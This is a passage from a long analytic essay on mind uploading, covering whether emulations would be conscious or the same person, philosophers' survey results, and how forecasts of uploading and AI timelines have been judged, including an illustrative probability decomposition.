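4. It would not vanish at a single step.
5. It would not fade.
6. It therefore stays, and a fully replaced brain is conscious. So is any other system with the same organisation, including an upload made from a scan.

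Chalmers assumes the claim about duplicating neurons to see what follows from it, and it is the easiest claim to attack. Besides passing on spikes, a neuron releases gases and other chemicals that drift to distant cells, it draws on the local blood supply, and some of its firing may help to regulate its own energy use. Seth objects that perhaps only a living neuron could do all of this. The obvious reply is that a replacement has to copy only the effects that matter to the rest of the brain, but nobody has a list of those effects.

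The person's behaviour can't show whether she is still conscious, because it would be the same either way. If the machine parts are perfect, they will make her say "I can still see the red curtains" whether or not she sees anything. Chalmers expects partial uploads to convince almost everybody, because people will meet friends who have had the procedure and seem quite normal. He is probably right about that, but their seeming normal would confirm only that the parts work.

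A critic might add that the person's experience could change into a different kind of experience, or that there could be no fact about whether she is conscious halfway through. Chalmers answers the first possibility by imagining a switch that passes control of her vision back and forth between the old neurons and the new circuit. If the two produced different experiences, the colours she saw would change with every flick of the switch and she would never notice.

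Chalmers argues against the idea that consciousness would disappear suddenly as the parts of a person's brain were gradually replaced. If replacing one component ended her consciousness, engineers could instead replace it in ten smaller pieces, then divide whichever piece made the difference. Either the loss would turn out to be gradual, or all of her experience would depend on something smaller than a neuron. The objection is that nature contains thresholds. Water cooled by a fraction of a degree can freeze, and integrated information theory allows a small change in wiring to abruptly change which system is conscious. A sudden end is therefore less absurd than Chalmers suggests, at least for someone who already accepts a theory that predicts one.

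The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. But people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, say they can see. The comparison is imperfect, since those patients walk into furniture and invent explanations. The person in Chalmers's story reasons and behaves normally, so it is hard to see how she could be so mistaken. Searle imagined a different case, in which a patient feels her experience shrinking but hears her own voice say that all is well.

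The argument's final step goes from a brain gradually replaced by machines to a program built from a scan. That step could fail if consciousness depended on a system's history as well as its present organisation. The objection is weak for uploads, because they get their organisation from a brain with an ordinary history.

The argument is therefore persuasive for perfect replacements but much less so for real ones. An emulation models only the features its builders thought important, and if they left out something necessary for consciousness, Chalmers's reasoning would not apply to it.

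### Helen's afternoon

Suppose an upload would be conscious, and technicians scan Helen at noon without harming her. They start the upload at one, and Helen dies of an unrelated illness at six. At three, two people remember Helen's breakfast, but only the one in the original body remembers lunch, which she ate after the scan. Which of them is Helen?

The upload might be exactly like Helen as she was at noon and still be a different person, just as two new coins can be alike in every detail and still be two coins.

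On the psychological view, a later person is Helen if that person's memories, character and intentions derive from hers in the right way. At three o'clock this is true of both. But they can't both be Helen, because then they would be the same person, yet at six one dies and the other carries on. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre compares this to an early embryo that splits into twins. Neither twin is numerically the same thing as the embryo, though it is odd to say that the embryo died.

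Many psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if there is no branching. The strange result is that neither the woman nor the upload is Helen, who stopped existing at one o'clock, during lunch, because somebody in another building started a program. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that, if this were true, Martians with a good enough scanner could end his existence in mid-sentence without his noticing.

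A narrower version of the psychological view avoids this by requiring the same brain to carry the memories forward. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls it arguably the standard view of personal identity. Under this version, the woman is Helen throughout, the upload is a new person, and Helen dies at six.

The biological view gives the same answer for a simpler reason. Helen is an animal, and the animal dies at six. Olson's argument, the strongest case against surviving a scan, applies whether people are animals or brains, because both are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as bodies do, but it can't lose all of it at once and continue to exist. An upload receives only information from the scan, and a material thing can't be sent as information, just as a dog can't be sent by telegraph.

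Some defenders of uploading reply that a person is a pattern, which could exist in a brain and then in a computer. Olson answers that a pattern in this sense is like the text of *Moby-Dick*, which many copies share and which never changes. But a person changes, for example by getting hungry or falling asleep, so on his view a person must be something that has the pattern, not the pattern itself.

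On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view, a person can survive in a new body if nothing else continues them more closely. At three o'clock the woman is the closer continuer, so she is Helen and the upload is not. At six the upload is the only living continuer of Helen as she was at noon, which suggests that it becomes Helen. But it does not continue Helen as she was at five, because nothing that happened to her after the scan affected it. The woman at noon and the woman at five were the same person, so the theory needs a further rule to determine whether that person is still alive.

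Michael Cerullo defends branching identity, the view that a person can continue in more than one place. On this view, Helen's consciousness continues in both the woman and the upload, and one branch ends at six. His evidence comes from brain surgery. People who lose one hemisphere remain themselves, and cutting the connections between the hemispheres seems to leave two centres of consciousness, each with an equal claim to be the patient. He therefore proposes that any successor with at least half of the original's psychological structure continues the original. An article from Carboncopies also argues for branching in cases where the person is awake during a harmless scan.

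The logical problem remains that one thing can't be two things. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* addresses this by distinguishing a type from its tokens, as one word can appear twice on a page. Olson describes another solution, in which there were two people all along who shared every moment until noon, like two railway lines that use the same track before they divide. He thinks this is the best available defence of uploading. Both solutions are consistent, but they change what most people mean when they ask whether they will survive.

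Derek Parfit concluded that what matters is having somebody in the future with the right psychological links to the person now, and that it is less important whether that somebody is the same person. He discussed a case very like Helen's, in which a machine copies a traveller to Mars and leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart. Parfit thought that dying while the copy lived on was about as good as ordinary survival. On this view, Helen at five o'clock should regard her death much as she would regard a drug that erased her memory of the afternoon.

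Many people stop agreeing at the comparison with the drug. Olson tests it by imagining that kidnappers are going to scan you harmlessly, create a conscious upload and torture either the upload or the person with your body. You must choose which before the scan. If the scan preserved what matters, a selfish person would not care which was tortured. Olson would much rather it was the upload, and he suspects that most people would agree. Because he chooses before the scan, he can't be favouring the person he has already turned out to be. But he admits that his reactions could be mistaken, and Parfit's aim was to change reactions like these.

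Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, argues that there may be more to discover about personal identity. Before people knew about DNA, it would have been reasonable to say that a man who acted as a child's father, and whom everyone treated as the father, simply was the father. Genetics then revealed a further fact that many people cared about. A future science of consciousness might do the same, though Kent has no idea what such a fact would look like.

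### If the scan kills her

Now suppose that the noon scan destroys Helen's brain, and the technicians start the upload at one as before.

| View | Is the upload Helen after a harmless scan? | Is it Helen if the scan kills her? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological, no branching allowed | No, and neither is the woman | Yes |
| Psychological, same brain required | No | No |
| Biological | No | No |
| Closest continuer | Not while the woman lives; disputed afterwards | Yes |
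| Branching identity | Yes, and so is the woman | Yes |
| Parfit | Has what matters, whether or not it is Helen | Has what matters, whether or not it is Helen |

Only two of these views make the upload's identity depend on what happened to Helen's body. Whether or not her body survives, the same program starts in the same state on the same computer. On the view that forbids branching, a technician who learned at half past twelve that the scan had done no harm could save Helen by killing her before one o'clock. Any theory that implies this is mistaken in some way.

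Chalmers presents an argument against uploading. If a scan leaves the original person unharmed, the upload is not that person. If the upload is not that person in this case, it is not that person when the scan kills them either, so destructive scanning is a form of death. People who accept branching, in which one person continues as two, reject the first claim, and closest-continuer theorists reject the second. Chalmers thinks the better reply is to treat a harmless scan as branching, but he grants that this raises uncomfortable questions, such as who would own the original person's house.

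Killing Helen does make one difference, because after a destructive scan nobody has lived through an afternoon that the upload can't remember, and nobody is alive at five o'clock, afraid of dying at six. This makes the destructive scan slightly better for someone who accepts branching or agrees with Parfit, because less is lost, but not for anyone who thinks the upload is somebody else.

The hour between noon and one, when Helen would exist only as a file, may also matter. Olson reports that Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider reject uploading because it would leave a gap in a person's existence, and they think material things can't have gaps. Olson also rejects uploading but says he can't follow their argument. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and puts it back together the next day, most people would say the owner gets the same watch back, which suggests that material things can have gaps.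 But the watch still has its original parts, while the upload has none of Helen's.

### Whether going slowly helps

Gradual replacement looks much safer, because a copy never exists alongside the original. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one month's replacement kills him, and if none does, he survives the whole process. Chalmers then speeds the process up, from years to hours to seconds. He suggests that if the man survives at every speed, he should also survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

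Keith Wiley and Randal Koene use similar reasoning to argue that either gradual replacement and scanning both preserve the person or neither does. Replacing the brain's neurons at a thousand a second would take about a thousand days. If that preserves the person and instant replacement does not, then either some exact speed separates survival from death or people can partly survive. They find both unacceptable.

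Weber replies that ordinary objects already work this way. A garage that replaces a car's parts over ten years returns the same car, and one that replaces them all overnight returns a different car. He attributes the difference to how much of an object's present state was caused by its own established parts. In his simple model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become established. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97% of the parts established at any moment, replacing five leaves 85%, replacing ten leaves 70%, and replacing everything at once leaves none. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases, as with heaps of sand and bald heads. He concludes that a person might survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

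The view that a person could survive gradual replacement of the brain is reasonable, and it answers Olson's objection about matter, since some of the old brain is always present to carry the person forward. Schneider and Corabi disagree because they think gradual replacement raises the same problems as instant replacement.

Supporters of uploading may not expect that Weber's view would also remove much of the appeal of being software, including safety from accidents. If a person survives only while her hardware changes gradually, she can't move to another computer by sending a file, and restoring her from a backup after a fire would produce a new person.

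### What philosophers think

The best evidence of professional opinion is a 2020 survey of philosophers who publish in English. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers to a question about mind uploading, which it describes as "brain replaced by digital emulation":

| Answer | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Survival | 27.46% |
| Death | 54.23% |
| Other | 18.80% |

These figures cover 1,016 people and exclude 99 who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. The percentages add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. About 23% of invited philosophers completed the survey, and many of those who answered this question had volunteered for extra ones. The balance of answers was much the same among people who got the question in their compulsory set.

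The wording doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, so a philosopher who agreed with Weber could reasonably have given either answer. It also combines the questions of consciousness and identity, which another part of the survey helps to separate. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter, 35% called it survival and 40% called it death. Few people would doubt that the rebuilt traveller is conscious, since he is flesh and blood. The share who answered "death" was only 14 points higher for uploading, which suggests that most of the opposition is to copying and a smaller part comes from doubts about machines.

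According to PhilPeople, 39.19% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.83% rejected or leaned against it. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, at 33.04%, ahead of dualism at 21.96%.

A majority of philosophers can be wrong, and their opinions depend on theories they hold for other reasons. In a 2009 survey, Chalmers found that people who favoured a psychological view of identity judged teletransportation to be survival by 67% to 22%, while those who favoured a biological view judged it to be death by 70% to 12%. Still, twice as many philosophers in the later survey judged uploading to be death as judged it to be survival, which matters to anyone who describes uploading as a way to avoid death.

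### Which claims need which answer

Many claims about uploads don't depend on whether a copy would be conscious or the same person as the original. An uploaded AI safety researcher would be just as useful if it were neither, provided that it reasoned as the original did. If it felt nothing, its employers also wouldn't have to worry about its welfare.

| Claim | Must the upload be conscious? | Must it be the original person? |
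|---|---|---|
| Uploads could do useful work | No | No |
| Mistreating or deleting an upload could wrong it | Yes | No |
| A future populated by uploads would be worth having | Yes | No |
| An upload should inherit the original's property, debts and marriage | Probably | Yes, or the law must treat it so |
| Uploading saves a dying person's life | Yes | Yes, unless Parfit is right |

In a future full of uploads, scanning one brain and running it a million times would be cheaper than scanning a million brains. Kent asks whether a million identical runs of the same happy life are worth a million times as much as one run, or about the same as one. Anyone who adds up the value of future digital people has to answer this question.

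Courts could decide who owns an uploaded person's property without settling whether the upload is conscious, since companies own property and nobody thinks they are conscious. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) treats identity after uploading as partly a social construction, which would leave much of the decision about whether the upload is the same person to families, employers and the law. That may be enough to determine who owns the person's house, but it gives someone about to be uploaded no reason to be calm.

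A few people already have to act on their answer. Chalmers notes that anyone who arranges to have their brain preserved should decide what they want done with it, and Nectome's clients can leave instructions that refuse destructive uploading. Someone who holds the biological view has reason to ask to wait until the brain itself can be revived, even though chemical fixation makes revival much less likely.

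The answers also affect whether delaying AI is worthwhile. If everyone is preserved and a ten-year delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, revival needs at least a 29% chance of working. Suppose revival means uploading, and someone gives a 60% chance that an upload would be conscious and a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be the same person. Together those chances come to 30%, so the technology itself would need about a 97% chance of working to reach 29%.

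## How forecasts of uploading have been judged

Any plan or argument that relies on uploading, such as the case for delaying AI while brain preservation improves, needs an estimate of how likely uploading is to work. Nobody has uploaded a person yet, so the published forecasts have no track record. People have judged them indirectly by running prediction contests, surveying experts, looking back at older promises, and checking how well the same forecasters do on other subjects.

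### A 1% chance

Metaculus is a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events and win points for accuracy. Each question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event happened. In July 2024, will_aldred posted the most relevant question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In November 2025, the combined estimate of 76 forecasters was 1%. On a related question, whether uploading will happen before AGI, the estimate from 89 forecasters was also 1%.

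The panel beside *AI 2027* shows uploading arriving fifteen months after AGI. Writers who thought that date was about right would have to put the chance of uploading within five years above 50%, more than fifty times the Metaculus figure.

They may not have believed the date that firmly. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says they tried to choose the likeliest outcome only on the big points, such as when AI takes off and whether it turns against people, and expected many of the details to be wrong. He recalls giving the goals they chose for the AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They also worried about making the story too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, yet there is an 84% chance that it happens at least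 once in five years. The uploading date could be one of those extraordinary details, though Lifland doesn't discuss it, and even a 10% chance would be ten times what Metaculus gives.

Forecasters may also expect slower progress after AGI than the scenario does, where AGI leads to superintelligence within months. Someone who expects that step to take a decade, or expects governments to stop it, has good reason to answer "no" on uploading. But on another Metaculus question, 88 forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. Together, the two forecasts are close to the position of Amodei, who expects very fast progress in medicine but late uploading.

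The 1% estimate is still weak evidence. It comes from only 76 forecasters and is a year old. The question closes in January 2036, more than eleven years after it opened, so forecasters have little reason to update their answers. The date five years after AGI will fall before the question closes only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Forecasters also lose no points by ignoring futures in which AI kills everyone, because no one would be left to score them.

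The scoring makes the problem worse for very unlikely events. Metaculus scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 3% loses about 0.013 on average, using natural logarithms, while one who says 30% when the true chance is 50% loses about 0.087, nearly seven times as much. Forecasters therefore have little incentive to work out whether the chance of uploading is 1% or 3%, although the difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to pay for brain preservation.

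Any estimate also depends on the grade of success that the written test requires. A company could announce an upload, as Eon did with its fly, long before anybody could show that the program had a particular person's memories. A strict test might therefore give a "no" for years after a loose one gave a "yes".

### What experts say

Surveys can ask people who know more, but respondents don't usually gain or lose anything by being right or wrong. The survey closest to this subject, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), questioned 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that can have experiences. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 academics from philosophy and other fields, and seven professional forecasters. Respondents had to ignore any system with much less capacity for welfare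 than a typical human, so an emulated fly would not have counted.

| Kind of system | Median chance that it could in principle have experiences | Median chance that it will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation, including whole brain emulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning, such as chatbots | 70% | 50% |
| Other designs, such as brain-like chips | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | – | 20% |

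The respondents were therefore more confident that an emulation could be conscious than that a chatbot could, but they expected a conscious chatbot to come first. Some explained in written comments that investment in machine learning is far larger, that scanning and computing hold emulation back, and that past projects to simulate brains have missed their goals. Caviola and Saad report that some respondents thought emulations, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. Others thought AI could speed up the development of emulations.

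These comments are sometimes the only part of the survey that bears on dates, because Caviola and Saad never asked when emulation would arrive. The 15% is the chance that emulation will lead to conscious machines before any other approach does. Someone who was sure that the first emulations would arrive in 2035 and that chatbots would be conscious by 2030 would have to answer 0%.

The answers also differed between groups of respondents. The median probability that any digital mind would exist by 2040 was 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 50% among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven forecasters. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that they probably recruited too many people who think the subject important. They also warned respondents in the questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), that most of the questions were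 very speculative and had less precise resolution criteria than usual.

The same problem is more serious in a survey of people who work in brain preservation. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners, and 22 responded. Of the ways to revive someone preserved by today's methods, the group judged whole brain emulation most likely to arrive first, though they disagreed on whether it would count as revival. Several of the paper's authors work for companies or foundations that preserve people. They acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

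McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners whether long-term memory lies mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, and 81% of the 21 who answered agreed. In the 2024 survey, 70.5% of neuroscientists had agreed with much the same statement. Enthusiasm for preservation evidently shifts the answer, but not by much, and two practitioners changing their minds would move the 81% figure by almost ten points.

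Expert opinion can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two large surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. These milestones sound similar, but their dates are 69 years apart. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 for a human emulation comes from a single survey, so it can't show how quickly their opinions might change.

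### Promises that came due

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. His Blue Brain Project in Switzerland was already trying to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union took up related goals in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. It ended in 2023 without producing the model Markram had described. According to Schons, the effort produced useful tools and data, but several of its goals proved harder than expected. He cites a Blue Brain model with 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain and one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human's.

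Judged only by its number of neurons, the 2024 Fudan simulation could count as fulfilling Markram's forecast five years late, but those neurons were much simpler than the ones he had in mind.

The failure is fair evidence against promises of that kind, but weaker evidence that the original plan was impossible, because the project did not stick to it. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management, and its organisers then moved it towards shared databases and computing tools. Markram was also seeking funding when he made the promise, which gave him a reason to name an early date.

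The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011, published a timetable for reaching immortality. It forecast that a person would control a robot body by thought in 2020 or earlier, that a robot would house a living human brain by 2025, and that a person's mind would be transferred to an artificial brain by 2035. People with implants have moved robotic arms, which is part of the first stage, but nobody has put a human brain into a robot. The third stage, which was always the hardest, is due in nine years.

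The inventor Ray Kurzweil has been more careful. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for uploading. In the 2024 sequel, he expects tiny robots to copy a living person's brain in the early 2040s. His date has slipped by only a few years in two decades, and it is too early to judge it wrong. Kurzweil has also long predicted human-level AI by 2029, which looks reasonable now. He could be right about AI and still be wrong about uploading, because human-level AI doesn't depend on progress in scanning brain tissue.

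In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) forecast which would arrive first, uploads or software as intelligent as a person. He reasoned that computers would probably match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to write such software. Engineers could then copy a brain without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom later argued. Hanson thought this scenario "rather likely", and in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* he still assumed that emulations would come first.

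Hanson's forecast that brain emulation would arrive before AGI now looks very unlikely to come true. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance to uploading before AGI, which is roughly what he predicted. Hanson was right that people could build an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, but he compared only copying brains and programming machines directly. Companies instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing. Caviola and Saad report a comment that people used to expect digital minds before AGI and that language models reversed this expectation.

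All of these forecasts leaned towards uploading being close or coming first. That doesn't show that every early date is wrong. Enthusiasts publish dates more often than doubters do, and a doubter who predicts each year that uploading won't happen that year will be right until it does. The old dates also assumed that people would do most of the research, so they are a good reason to distrust a human team that promises an upload in ten years, but a weaker reason to distrust someone who expects millions of superhuman AIs to do the work.

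Individual parts of the technology have done much better than the grand promises. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost $16,500 per neuron. Schons puts the present cost at about $100 per neuron for animals with fewer than a million neurons, but more than $1,000 per neuron for mice.

### Grading the part about AI

Forecasters can also check the early part of a scenario and use the result to decide how far to trust the rest. Kokotajlo has a good record by this measure. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted restrictions on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also got plenty wrong, as *AI 2027* acknowledges.

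In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. The group calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 100% means that the world moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The average pace across categories was about 65%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the group didn't want one subject to dominate.

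The story's details varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, scores in the story rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best real model scored 74.5%. The lowest mark, about 17%, was for how much AI had sped up AI research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of where things stood when the story began. Such a grade therefore reflects changes in the graders' opinions as well as actual events.

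By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at roughly 70–90%. It also recorded a clear miss on the story's prediction that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026.

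A much larger change came in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on a measure closely related to the one where it had lagged most in February. Three months before that calculation, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

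This is useful evidence about the date of AGI. The scenario that many people called absurdly fast was roughly right about the direction and, on an important measure, too slow. But it also shows how much the forecasts of people who study AI full time can change in a single quarter.

All 15 graded predictions were about AI, including the money and computing behind it, and none concerned microscopes, brain tissue or the rules by which synapses change. The panel's earliest date for uploading is April 2028, when it becomes an emerging technology, so nobody can grade the uploading forecast yet.

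All the scenario's dates could be adjusted to match the graded pace. The panel's uploading date is 42 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 42 months becomes about 65, which moves uploading from October 2028 to late summer 2030. But this assumes that growing neurons and testing emulated mice speed up and slow down along with AI benchmarks. The time between superintelligence and uploading would need its own grade, since a forecaster can have an excellent record on superintelligence with no record on uploading.

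Neuroscience offers predictions that could be graded soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting intermediate milestones, and the 2025 report on brain emulation supplies some. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism. They define "whole" as more than 90% of the neurons at once, which would make a good written test for a forecast. As a baseline, Schons reports that the best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's neurons, 50% of a worm's, 2% of a mouse's, 1% of a fruit fly's and almost none of a human's, often at well below the ideal speed.

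Schons thinks that good whole-brain recording could come soon for small insects but perhaps not until late this century for mice, if ever. If AI is about to transform laboratory neuroscience, recording in mice ought to start improving much faster than he expects within a few years. If the 2025 report's projection is right, the cost of mapping a neuron should approach $1 by 2030. Checking these two predictions would test the claim that the early dates depend on, that progress in AI carries over to brain research, though meeting them would not prove that uploading is near.

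### A date credited to the wrong work

Some forecasts gain authority by repetition, so their sources are worth checking. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues cites Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for an estimate of about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. That date is the median from a Monte Carlo model that Sandberg published alone in 2014. The roadmap does not give the estimate, but says human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if detailed electrical models of neurons are enough.

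The error makes the number look better supported than it is, because it credits one man's guesses to an expert workshop. The review also leaves out Sandberg's warning that the chance falls to 40% once the runs without enough computing power are counted. A reader who sees 2064 in both the review and Sandberg's paper might also mistake it for two independent estimates.

Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the human authors then checked it. They report finding invented papers, misattributed quotations and references to the wrong version of a paper, and they say that every co-author independently reviewed every reference. They still missed this mistake, whether a person or a model made it. It doesn't affect the review's conclusions, which are about AGI, but it matters more to anyone who uses the review as a source on emulation, since a decision about brain preservation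 could depend on the difference between 50% and 40%.

### Multiplying the steps

Another way to check a forecast is to break it into steps, give each a probability and multiply them. The example below uses invented numbers to show how to calculate the probability that somebody will have a working upload of a particular person by 2045, whether or not the upload is conscious.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI greatly speeds up laboratory science. If it does, most of the steps become more likely, but the last becomes less likely, because AI that powerful might cause a disaster or frighten governments into halting the work.

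| Step | Overall | If AI speeds up laboratory science | If it does not | Once the steps above have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scan captures everything that matters | 60% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Researchers learn how neurons respond and change | 50% | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Computers can run the result | 80% | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| Somebody pays for it and the law allows it | 60% | 70% | 50% | 69% |
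| No halt or catastrophe stops the work | 70% | 60% | 80% | 61% |
| All five | 10% | 29% | 2% | 15% |

Multiplying the "overall" column gives 10%, which is too low because it treats the five steps as independent when they share a cause. If the scan succeeds, AI is probably good at laboratory science, so researchers have probably learned the neurons' rules too. The chance of the second step therefore rises from 50% to 65% once the first has succeeded. Averaging the chances in the two worlds, 29% and 2%, gives 15%, as does multiplying the last column.

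The last step has the opposite effect. If the chance of a halt or catastrophe were 30% in both worlds, the total would be 17%. If the chance were instead 55% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one, the total would fall to 12%.

The number of steps also changes the answer. Scanning a brain involves stages such as fixing, cutting, staining, photographing and tracing it. If a forecaster lists ten such stages, giving each a 95% chance makes the scan 60% likely, as in the table, while giving each 80% makes it 11% likely. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 80% or 95% sure that tissue will stain evenly, so a long list of stages can make almost anything look very unlikely.

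This suggests one way a figure like the 1% on Metaculus could arise without anybody being very pessimistic. A forecaster who gave five steps a 40% chance each and multiplied them would get about 1% (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Nobody knows whether the 76 forecasters reasoned like this. But suppose each 40% was an average of 75% in a world where AI transforms neuroscience and 5% in an equally likely world where it doesn't. The chance that all five steps succeed would then be about 12%, so the forecaster's answer would be twelve times too low even though the estimate for each step was right.
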